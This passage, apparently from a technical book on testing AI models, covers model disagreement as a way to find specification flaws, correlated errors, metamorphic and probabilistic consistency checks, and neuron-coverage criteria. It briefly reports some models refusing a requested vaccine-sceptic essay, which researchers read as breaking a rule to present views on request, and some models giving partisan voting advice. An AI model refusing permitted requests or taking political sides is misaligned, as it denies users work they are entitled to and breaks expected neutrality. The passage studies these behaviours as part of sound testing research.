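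They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. For each request, they also created variants in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

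Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered them. Comparing the texts directly would have been useless, because two models can give the same advice in different words. Instead, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposed a value to 6 for one that strongly favoured it, and then placed every model's answer on the scale. The disagreement score for a request x and a group of models M is

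D(x, M) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Two models reach it if one scores 3 and the other 6. More than 220,000 requests produced a significant disagreement between at least two of the models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

To find out whether disagreement between models pointed to bad rules, researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models from different companies judged each answer, and the majority decided whether to flag it as a breach or as unclear.

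| Result for the five models | Random requests | Requests with high disagreement among them |
|---|---|---|
| No answer flagged | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most. When five models respond in very different ways, at least one of them should satisfy a clear set of rules. If none does, the rules may contradict each other. For example, some requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering them broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume that users mean well. All five models were flagged on 0.7 per cent of the requests with the lowest disagreement scores and 9.7 per cent of those with the highest.

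The judges are a weak point. Any two agreed on only about 70 per cent of answers, partly because they read the specification differently. If one judge's flag had been enough, the 9.7 per cent figure would have been 49.4 per cent. Requests that divide models may also be harder in general, which would increase the number of breaches even under perfect rules. Disagreement is therefore most useful for choosing which few hundred of the 300,000 requests a person should read.

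### When both answers are acceptable

Models can disagree without any of them failing. When a user asked how to make a gun from household items for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification is not detailed enough to separate good answers from merely permitted ones. But a company might also be content to let its models answer either way.

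Another user, whose father had died, asked for a letter in his voice on his birthday. Three Claude models gently declined to speak as the father, a sharp difference from most of the other models. Reasonable people would disagree about that too. By contrast, when an undecided voter asked whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues judged Grok 4's answer a clear failure because a model should stay politically neutral. The disagreement score flags the letter and the voting advice in the same way, so deciding which is a fault requires a view about how a model should behave.

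The tolerance of 0.001 in the library tests is also a judgement about which differences matter, but engineers can agree on it once and apply it to every test. For open-ended text, people may have to make the judgement again for each kind of request.

### Are models wrong together?

Agreement between models can also mislead. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as breaking OpenAI's rule that a model should present any point of view on request. A search for disagreements would not have found this case, whether or not their interpretation is right.

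Pei and colleagues knew that DeepXplore could not find a mistake that every network made, but they thought such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Knight and Leveson's students had also worked independently, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Language models have even more in common, because companies train them on much of the same text.

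Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one Google model and one from the company Writer, but the two gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would reveal almost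 none of those errors.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong option more often than random guessers would. Where the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link with accuracy.

Suman Jana, who helped to create both frankencerts and DeepXplore, returned to the question nine years later. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

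FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate of shared errors if the models err independently, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent. With no correlation, both accept the same 0.5 per cent of false claims, so comparing them exposes nine in ten of the better model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, the shared errors rise to about 2.5 per cent of false claims, and comparing the models exposes only about half of the better model's mistakes.

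Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights from five families. They took each model's verdicts from its yes-or-no answers and from probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. With probes, a second model exposed only about 40 per cent of the better model's errors. Choosing the second model from another family helped little. With one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A tester may therefore gain more from a second model that is more accurate than from one that is less similar to the first.

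This experiment did not include the strongest models now in use, and the models it tested had to answer without working through the problem first. But larger panels seem to have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that nine leading models, used together as judges, supplied only about as much independent information as two.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, even though they agree with each other. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the type of question. It missed cases in which a model accepted the false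 claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent.

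## What does checking a model against itself reveal?

Asking a model about a claim and its opposite is a metamorphic test, which compares the model's answers with each other and so needs only one model. This helps when there is no second model to compare it with, or when a second model would make the same mistakes.

### Steering in the rain

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied metamorphic testing to networks that steer a car from camera images. A car should take a bend at about the same angle whether or not it is raining. They took pictures from a public driving dataset, added rain or fog with Photoshop filters, and checked whether the network still steered at about the same angle. They also blurred, brightened, shifted and rotated the pictures, and searched for combinations of changes that activated more of the network's neurons.

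Requiring exactly the same angle would have raised many false alarms, because a car can safely take most bends at slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore accepts the network's answer for an altered picture if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θₜ is the network's angle for the altered picture and θ̂ is the human label for the original. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and λ sets how much worse it may do on an altered one. The rule still needs labels, but one label serves for any number of altered copies.

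The networks output steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees. One of them, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06. With λ at 5, the rule would allow a squared error of 0.3, which is an error of about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees, a large error for a car.

Even so, DeepTest flagged 6,339 failures at that setting, in three networks that had done well in a public competition. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, nearly all from one network, and rain for 741. The counts depend heavily on λ, and doubling it to 10 cuts the failures in rain to 63. Tian and colleagues checked the flagged pictures and judged 130, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms.

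They had already screened out some doubtful relations, since rotating a picture by 30 degrees, for instance, may change the correct angle. They counted failures from a simple change, such as a rotation, only if the network's average error on the altered pictures stayed close to its error on the originals. But this screen would also discard a change that confused the network on nearly every picture, which a tester would want to know about.

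The filters were another weak point. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the objection that they cannot simulate complex weather. *DeepRoad* (2018), a successor to the work by Tian and colleagues, instead used a GAN, a neural network that learns to generate realistic images. The filters' artificial fog still helped with training. When Tian and colleagues retrained one network with some of the altered pictures, its error on other foggy pictures fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

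### Relations for language

Structure-invariant testing, a 2020 method for testing machine translation, swaps one word in a sentence for a similar one and checks that the translation keeps its structure. In German, "She repairs the pump" is "Sie repariert die Pumpe", and "She repairs the engine" is "Sie repariert den Motor". Both translations have the same structure, but a word-by-word comparison would flag the change from "die" to "den", even though it is correct because the nouns have different genders.

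CheckList, another testing method from 2020, includes invariance tests, which change the input in ways that should not affect the model's answer, and directional tests, which change it in ways that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, if a model scores how positive a film review is, changing the reviewer's name should not affect the score, and adding "I loved it" should not lower it.

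In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from a search of 1,024 papers. They built a tool, LLMorph, that applies 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed, but the rate ranged from almost zero to 80 per cent depending on the relation. In one failure, GPT-4 correctly answered that a description did not settle whether a man was performing, since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the description did settle the question.

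Cho and colleagues then checked 967 failures by hand and found that 62 per cent were real. The false-alarm rate of 38 per cent is normal for this kind of test, though it would be intolerable for a crash detector. Cho and colleagues list eight earlier studies of translation testing whose highest false-alarm rates ranged from 22 to 57 per cent.

### When no person knows the answer

All these tests could have used labels instead of relations, though labeling would have taken effort. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same idea to questions that nobody can label.

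Their clearest case is Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can see whether Leela wins its games, but no person is good enough to say whether its score for a single position is right. Even a beginner, however, can see that some positions are equivalent. If a position has no castling and no pawns, which move in only one direction, rotating the board doesn't affect play, so the score should stay the same.

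Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions without pawns and compared Leela's scores for rotated and reflected versions of each. The scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of the positions, and by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale, in 0.09 per cent. Leela was much more consistent on 400,000 positions from real games. Swapping the two players' pieces changed its score by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 per cent of them.

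Another check, which doesn't depend on symmetry, is that Leela's evaluation should barely change after it plays the move it rates best. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Large failures were rare, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and favours those with the largest inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many large failures as testing random positions did. Making Leela stronger by having it examine eight times as many continuations before scoring a position reduced failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

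The researchers applied a directional check to bail decisions, where people often disagree about the right answer. The check was that a longer or more serious criminal record should never help a suspect. But in 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail and then approved it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

### Forecasts that must add up

Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 55 per cent chance of not happening. These should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 115, so at least one is too high. The tester can't tell which, even after seeing the outcome, because an event with a 60 per cent chance may or may not happen. But the tester does know that at least one forecast is too high by 7.5 points or more, because the two errors must add up to 15 points whatever the true chance is.

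A bettor could exploit this. If we take the forecasts as fair prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 55 cents. The bettor sells the model both tickets for $1.15 and later pays out exactly $1. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution could produce it.

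Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the bettor's profit into a score for ten different rules of probability. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the score is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. The forecasts of 60 and 55 per cent score about 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what 50 and 60 per cent would score. The formula is stricter near the extremes. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent are also 10 points off in total, but they score 0.057, since a small error matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

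Later models still fail consistency checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it to forecast real upcoming events and their negations in separate queries. Each pair of forecasts should total 100 per cent, but the root-mean-square gap from 100 was about 22 percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large gaps, so a typical gap was probably smaller.

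In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit per $1 ticket that a bettor could guarantee, which is 7.5 cents in the example above. This profit equals the least by which the worst forecast could be wrong. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The worst of Mistral's 14 forecasts for each stock was therefore wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average, which Andrews and Sarkar could calculate before the market opened.

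### Consistent but wrong

A model that makes the same mistake on both inputs passes the test, as the parabola did when it stood in for a sine. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by running their relations on questions that already had labels:

| | Relation holds | Relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

When the original answer was wrong, the relation held nearly three times out of four. Some of those "wrong" answers were acceptable alternatives to the label, especially when the models had to name the relationship between two people or things. But the relations missed an even larger share of errors in the other tasks. The upper right cell is more encouraging because it shows problems an ordinary test set would have missed, where the model got the labelled question right but failed on a variant.

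A model asked for forecasts can pass several checks by answering 50 per cent to everything. Its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100 per cent, and every paraphrase gets the same answer. Paleka and colleagues think it is much harder to pass many different checks without a coherent picture of the world. One of their checks tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. A model that always answers 50 per cent fails this check, since half of 50 per cent is 25, not 50. This check also correlated best with accuracy across the models they tested, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

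Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But better models may simply be better at both, and the correlation may not hold once developers start to aim for consistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models may seem more coherent partly because they are "more confidently degenerate", and that the betting score alone doesn't distinguish this from real coherence.

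Yuan and colleagues explain why repairing an inconsistency is harder than finding one. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The second chance can't be higher than the first. Changing both to 45 per cent removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was right and the repair made it wrong.

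They compared several repairs on GPT-5.1's forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a fall is an improvement:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
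| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last repair removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model produced the most accurate forecasts because it had access to the reasoning behind the differing forecasts. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7 per cent.

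### When the relation is false

One relation in Cho and colleagues' catalogue is that adding a negation to a statement should reverse the answer. But the sentence "A woman is playing a guitar" doesn't establish either that she is a professional or that she is *not* one, so a model that correctly gives the same answer for both statements would break the relation. A tester can avoid this by applying the relation only when the first answer is a definite yes or no, and LLMorph discards tests that don't meet a relation's stated conditions.

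Conditions are harder to write for relations that depend on meaning. Replacing "great" with "superb" should not change the answer to most questions about a film, but it may reasonably raise a sentiment score. LLMorph also made some changes badly. When adding a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?", it produced "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. In other cases it compared the answers wrongly. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but the tool treated the two answers as a contradiction. Each false alarm takes up a person's time, so Cho and colleagues suggest starting with the relations that have proved most reliable.

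Logical relations between forecasts are easier to check. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the related questions and used a language model to reject any that lacked the intended relation. People then reviewed 50 approved groups of questions for each of three kinds of relation and found no mistakes. If 6 per cent of the approved groups had been faulty, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50 would have been only about one in 20, so the true rate is probably below 6 per cent.

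### Noise

Two answers from a language model may also differ by chance, even when the question is identical. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times. Only 28 per cent failed in all ten runs, though 62 per cent failed in more than half. Repetition helps identify stable failures, but it takes ten times as much computation and doesn't show which failures are real. Failures caused by a badly altered input were the most stable, because every run used the same bad input.

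Randomness explains only part of the inconsistency in forecasts. Fluri and colleagues asked models exactly the same question four times and concluded that chance accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements between paraphrases. For 95 per cent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs, so averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent.

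### Who chooses the relations?

A tester finds only the inconsistencies that the chosen relations can expose. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), a later description of Cho and colleagues' tool, users can run the tool on any amount of unlabelled text, but they still choose the relations. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) automates that choice, but the search still needs a set of relations to choose from.

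The choice of relation matters because a model that improves on one may get worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent of questions, but large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the reverse pattern in a small model trained to forecast. Its average betting score across all of Paleka and colleagues' checks improved by 15 per cent, but its negation score got 46 per cent worse.

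Andrews and Sarkar's method covers everything that the laws of probability imply about a set of events, so a person only has to choose the events, not list the relations one by one. The choice of events still affects the result. They found more incoherence when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days.

The wording matters too. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and some other irrelevant remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared. A tester might naturally have asked the questions together and missed the problem.

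## What could coverage mean in a network without code paths?

A tester who compares a model's answers still has to choose the inputs. DeepXplore and DeepTest both favoured inputs that activated new neurons, much as AFL keeps inputs that take new edges. A network has no edges in AFL's sense, so researchers have proposed other things to measure. According to Guo and colleagues, some proposals measure a model's internal states, and others measure its inputs or outputs. The best-known proposals count neurons.

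### Why line coverage fails

Some safety standards require a particular coverage figure. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a European space standard that requires 100 per cent statement coverage at two of its criticality levels. A neural network could meet that requirement with almost no testing, because nearly every input runs the same code. For most of the networks Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input ran every line.

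They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as activated if its output is above a chosen threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of tests T is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, N is the set of all neurons, and the bars count the members of a set. Pei and colleagues compared the two measures on ten random inputs for each of their 15 networks, with a threshold of 0.75:

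| Task (three networks each) | Line coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Spotting malicious PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 100% | 10.0–28.6% |

Adding tests can raise a network's neuron coverage even when its line coverage can't go any higher, but that doesn't make neuron coverage a useful measure. The share of pixels that are pure white in at least one test picture would also start low and rise with more tests.

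Pei and colleagues offer better evidence that active neurons reflect what a network is doing. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, a typical picture activated about 84. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two pictures of different digits shared 46, so activation depends on the digit. But 46 is still more than half of the active neurons, and two random sets of 84 would share only about 26.

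### Two neurons and a wrong answer

A very small network is enough to show what neuron coverage can miss. This one has two neurons and is meant to return the larger of two non-negative numbers:

output = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

ReLU(z) means max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network just adds its inputs. It passes the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) because the sum in each case equals the larger number, which is the correct answer. Each test activates a different neuron, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent with a threshold of 0. But for the input (1, 1), the network returns 2 when the correct answer is 1.

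Neither test turned both neurons on at once. A tester could therefore try to cover every activation pattern, which is the record of which neurons are on for one input. This network has four patterns, and two more tests cover the remaining two. The input (0, 0) leaves both neurons off and correctly gives 0. The input (1, 0.001) turns both on and gives 1.001, which passes if the tester accepts errors of up to 0.01. All four tests pass and cover every pattern, but the network still gets (1, 1) wrong. Its error always equals the smaller input. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 98 per cent of its answers are off by more than 0.01.

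A stricter tolerance would have exposed the error on (1, 0.001). But tests of image recognisers have a built-in tolerance, because the network's answer is the label with the highest score, and all the scores can be slightly wrong without changing which label that is.

Larger networks also have far too many patterns to cover. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so a digit reader with one layer of 100 neurons could have about 10³⁰. At ten billion tests a second, covering them all would take about four trillion years. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compares covering every pattern to running every possible path through a program, and calls it computationally intractable.

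### Finer ways to count

Ma and colleagues proposed several criteria between these two extremes. For most of them, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output.

The k-multisection criterion divides that range into k equal sections and requires the tests to reach all of them:

KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

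Suppose a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training, and k is 5. Tests that give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 reach two of the five sections, so the neuron's coverage is 40 per cent. The output of 12 doesn't count here because it is outside the range.

Boundary coverage counts only outputs outside the range. If U is the number of neurons that some test drives above their range, and L the number that some test drives below it, then

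NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

A version called strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper end, U / |N|. Many ReLU neurons can't go below the range seen in training, because their output can't be negative and was already zero for at least one training example. A network made up only of such neurons can't get above 50 per cent boundary coverage.

Top-k coverage compares the neurons within each layer. It is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

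TKNC(T) = |{n : n is in the top k of its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

Ma and colleagues also counted how many different combinations of top-k neurons the tests produced across all the layers. In two large image networks, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations, even when k was 1. At that level of detail, the measure is little more than a count of the tests. AFL ignores the overall order of jumps to avoid a similar problem.

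All these percentages depend heavily on the settings. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, applied the criteria to several networks with their standard test sets. Two of the networks gave these results:

| Criterion | LeNet-1 (digits) | ResNet20 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
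| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 99% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 14% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 10 | 95% | 99% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 60% | 71% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Top-10 coverage | 89% | 65% |

The same tests appear to cover almost all of ResNet20 with a threshold of 0.5 and very little of it with a threshold of 0.75. The number of tests can also limit coverage. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through a network with k set to 10,000 sections per neuron. Each photograph could reach at most one section per neuron, so coverage could not exceed 50 per cent. They reported 13.5 per cent.

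The finer criteria don't expose the fault in the two-neuron network either. If its training inputs ran from 0 to 1, these tests reach the highest possible score on each criterion, and every one of them passes:

| Criterion | Passing tests that are enough |
|---|---|
| Multisection coverage, k = 5 | (0.1, 0), (0.3, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.7, 0), (0.9, 0) and the same pairs reversed |
| Boundary coverage | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
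| Top-1 coverage | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

All these criteria measure one neuron at a time, or its rank within a layer, but the failure depends on the values of both neurons together.

### A rule from aviation

To capture how neurons affect one another, Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed and that aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, line 3 of `unit_price` gives a discount if the customer is a member or buys more than 100 items. A non-member who buys ten items gets no discount. Making the customer a member produces a discount, and so does raising the count above 100 instead, so three tests are enough.

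In their version for networks, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of the pair if

- the condition neuron switches between on and off,
- no other neuron in its layer switches, and
- the decision neuron switches.

Covering every pair is stricter than neuron coverage. A neuron that switches between two tests must be on in one of them, so tests that cover every pair also activate every decision neuron.

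Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small network in which three neurons, here called A, B and C, feed a fourth, D, which computes ReLU(2A − 7B + C). A neuron counts as on if its sum before ReLU is zero or more.

| Input | A | B | C | D's sum before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 (on) | 0 (on) | 0 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| (0, −1) | 0 (off) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | −14 (off) |

A and D switch while B and C don't, so these two tests cover the pair A and D. But it was B that turned D off. B rose from 0 to 2 without switching, which lowered D's sum by 14. Losing A's 0.4 lowered the sum by only 0.8, which alone would have left it at zero, and zero still counts as on. In a program, a condition that is false in both tests has the same value each time, but a neuron that stays on can still change a great deal. The rule therefore doesn't isolate the effect of one neuron the way MC/DC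 isolates the effect of one condition.

Sun and colleagues recognised that recording only whether a neuron is on or off leaves out a lot, so they added three related criteria that also count large changes in a neuron's value. The tester has to decide what counts as large. In their experiments, they required some values to at least double and others to grow at least fivefold, and they acknowledge that these thresholds were experimental.

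### Distance from the training data

Surprise coverage, from 2019, doesn't treat neurons separately. It takes the outputs of many neurons for one input and measures how far this set of numbers lies from the sets that the training data produced. That distance is the input's "surprise". Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, explain how it becomes a percentage. (This is a different Yuan from the one who studied forecasts.) The tester chooses a maximum surprise U and divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets. Then

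SC(T) = (buckets that contain at least one test) / m

If U is 10 and m is 5, tests with surprises of 1, 1.5 and 7 fill two of the five buckets, so coverage is 40 per cent. A test with a surprise of 15 doesn't count because it is above U.

This rewards a test set that includes both familiar and unusual inputs. But reducing an input to a single distance discards the direction. A blurred nine and an upside-down three could be equally far from the training data for different reasons and still land in the same bucket. Some versions are also slow because they compare each test with every training example. Yuan and colleagues found that one of them took more than 12 hours to assess a single set of test photographs, while faster criteria took a few minutes. That is too slow for a fuzzer that has to check coverage after every run.

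### Is a neuron like a branch?

The case for neuron coverage rests on three assumptions borrowed from ordinary software: that a network has units that act like branches, that a fault is located in particular units, and that exercising a unit can reveal a fault in it. If all three held, covering more neurons should expose more faults.

Pei and colleagues compare neurons to statements in a program, since each uses the results of earlier ones and passes on its own. They concede that a network has no explicit branches, but point out that a neuron with a lower output has less influence on later layers, and one with an output of zero has none. The comparison is fair for ReLU neurons. When one outputs zero, the rest of the network gives the same result as if the neuron weren't there, much as code on a branch that a program didn't take has no effect on the program's result.

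The comparison works less well at any threshold above zero. Code on a branch either runs or it doesn't, but a neuron with an output of 0.74 still affects the answer when the threshold is 0.75. Yuan and colleagues make this objection too. Usman and colleagues point out that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that the network's behaviour changes because the neurons' output values change. Covering a neuron once may therefore not be enough, so their tool also records how many tests cover each item.

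Many networks also use smooth functions, which have no natural point at which a neuron switches off. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a sum of −1 into an output of 0.27 and never reaches zero. Another common function, the hyperbolic tangent, turns a sum of −2 into −0.96, close to its minimum of −1. That output strongly affects the next layer, but neuron coverage counts the neuron as inactive because −0.96 is below any positive threshold.

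### Where is the fault?

A programmer can usually point to a faulty line of code. Pei and colleagues take a similar view of networks, citing research suggesting that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input independently of the others. They add that one can't always match a neuron to a feature.

Yuan and colleagues reject this view. They argue that the neurons in a layer are highly entangled, meaning they process the input together and their outputs rise and fall in related ways. A network uses a distributed representation when it encodes a feature as a pattern across many neurons, each of which helps to encode many features. Suppose that two neurons give outputs of 3 and 1 for a cat, 1 and 3 for a dog, and 2 and 2 for a fox. One picture of a cat activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent before the tester tries a dog or a fox.

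Yuan and colleagues trained a network to read digits, with only two neurons in one of its last layers, and plotted those neurons' outputs for many pictures. Each digit formed its own cluster of points, stretched in its own direction. Pictures of the digit 1 were enough to activate both neurons, so pictures of the other nine digits would have added nothing to neuron coverage.

Even in the network that adds two numbers instead of taking the larger one, neither neuron is clearly the cause of the error. Changing the first neuron to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) repairs the network, but so does changing only the second to ReLU(x₂ − x₁). In larger networks, the cause is usually even more spread out.

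### Does activating a neuron expose its fault?

Low code coverage is a useful warning because a faulty line can't cause a failure until it runs. Low neuron coverage is a much weaker warning, because a failure may depend on a combination of values in neurons that the tests have already activated many times. For example, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. A clown with a red nose activates both, and the network might mistake him for a car. They present this as a failure that ordinary tests would miss because such pictures are rare. But tests can cover both neurons without a clown, since an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) covered the two-neuron network.

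Dividing each neuron's range more finely doesn't solve this. If two neurons have five sections each, there are ten sections to cover but 25 combinations. Five well-chosen tests can reach all ten sections while trying only five of the combinations. With 100 neurons, there are 500 sections and 5¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Each of the three assumptions is partly true, at least for ReLU networks. Neurons can switch off, some respond mainly to one kind of input, and a neuron that no test has activated is a sign that something is untested. But together the assumptions support neuron coverage much more weakly than code coverage as a way to find failures, and experiments are needed to show whether it works.

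### Measuring spread instead of counting

Yuan and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop dividing neurons' outputs into covered and uncovered. A threshold discards most of the information in a continuous number, and a criterion that has reached its maximum can't guide a search. In one network for small photographs, the training pictures alone produced 100 per cent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. Yuan and colleagues also wanted a measure that accounted for how neurons vary together and had no settings for the tester to choose.

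Their criterion, NLC (short for Neural Coverage), measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread. For a single neuron it uses the variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons it uses the covariance, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. NLC adds up the absolute values of all of these:

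NLC(T) = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The outer sum runs over the layers, mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, and i and j run over the neurons in that layer. When i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is that neuron's variance.

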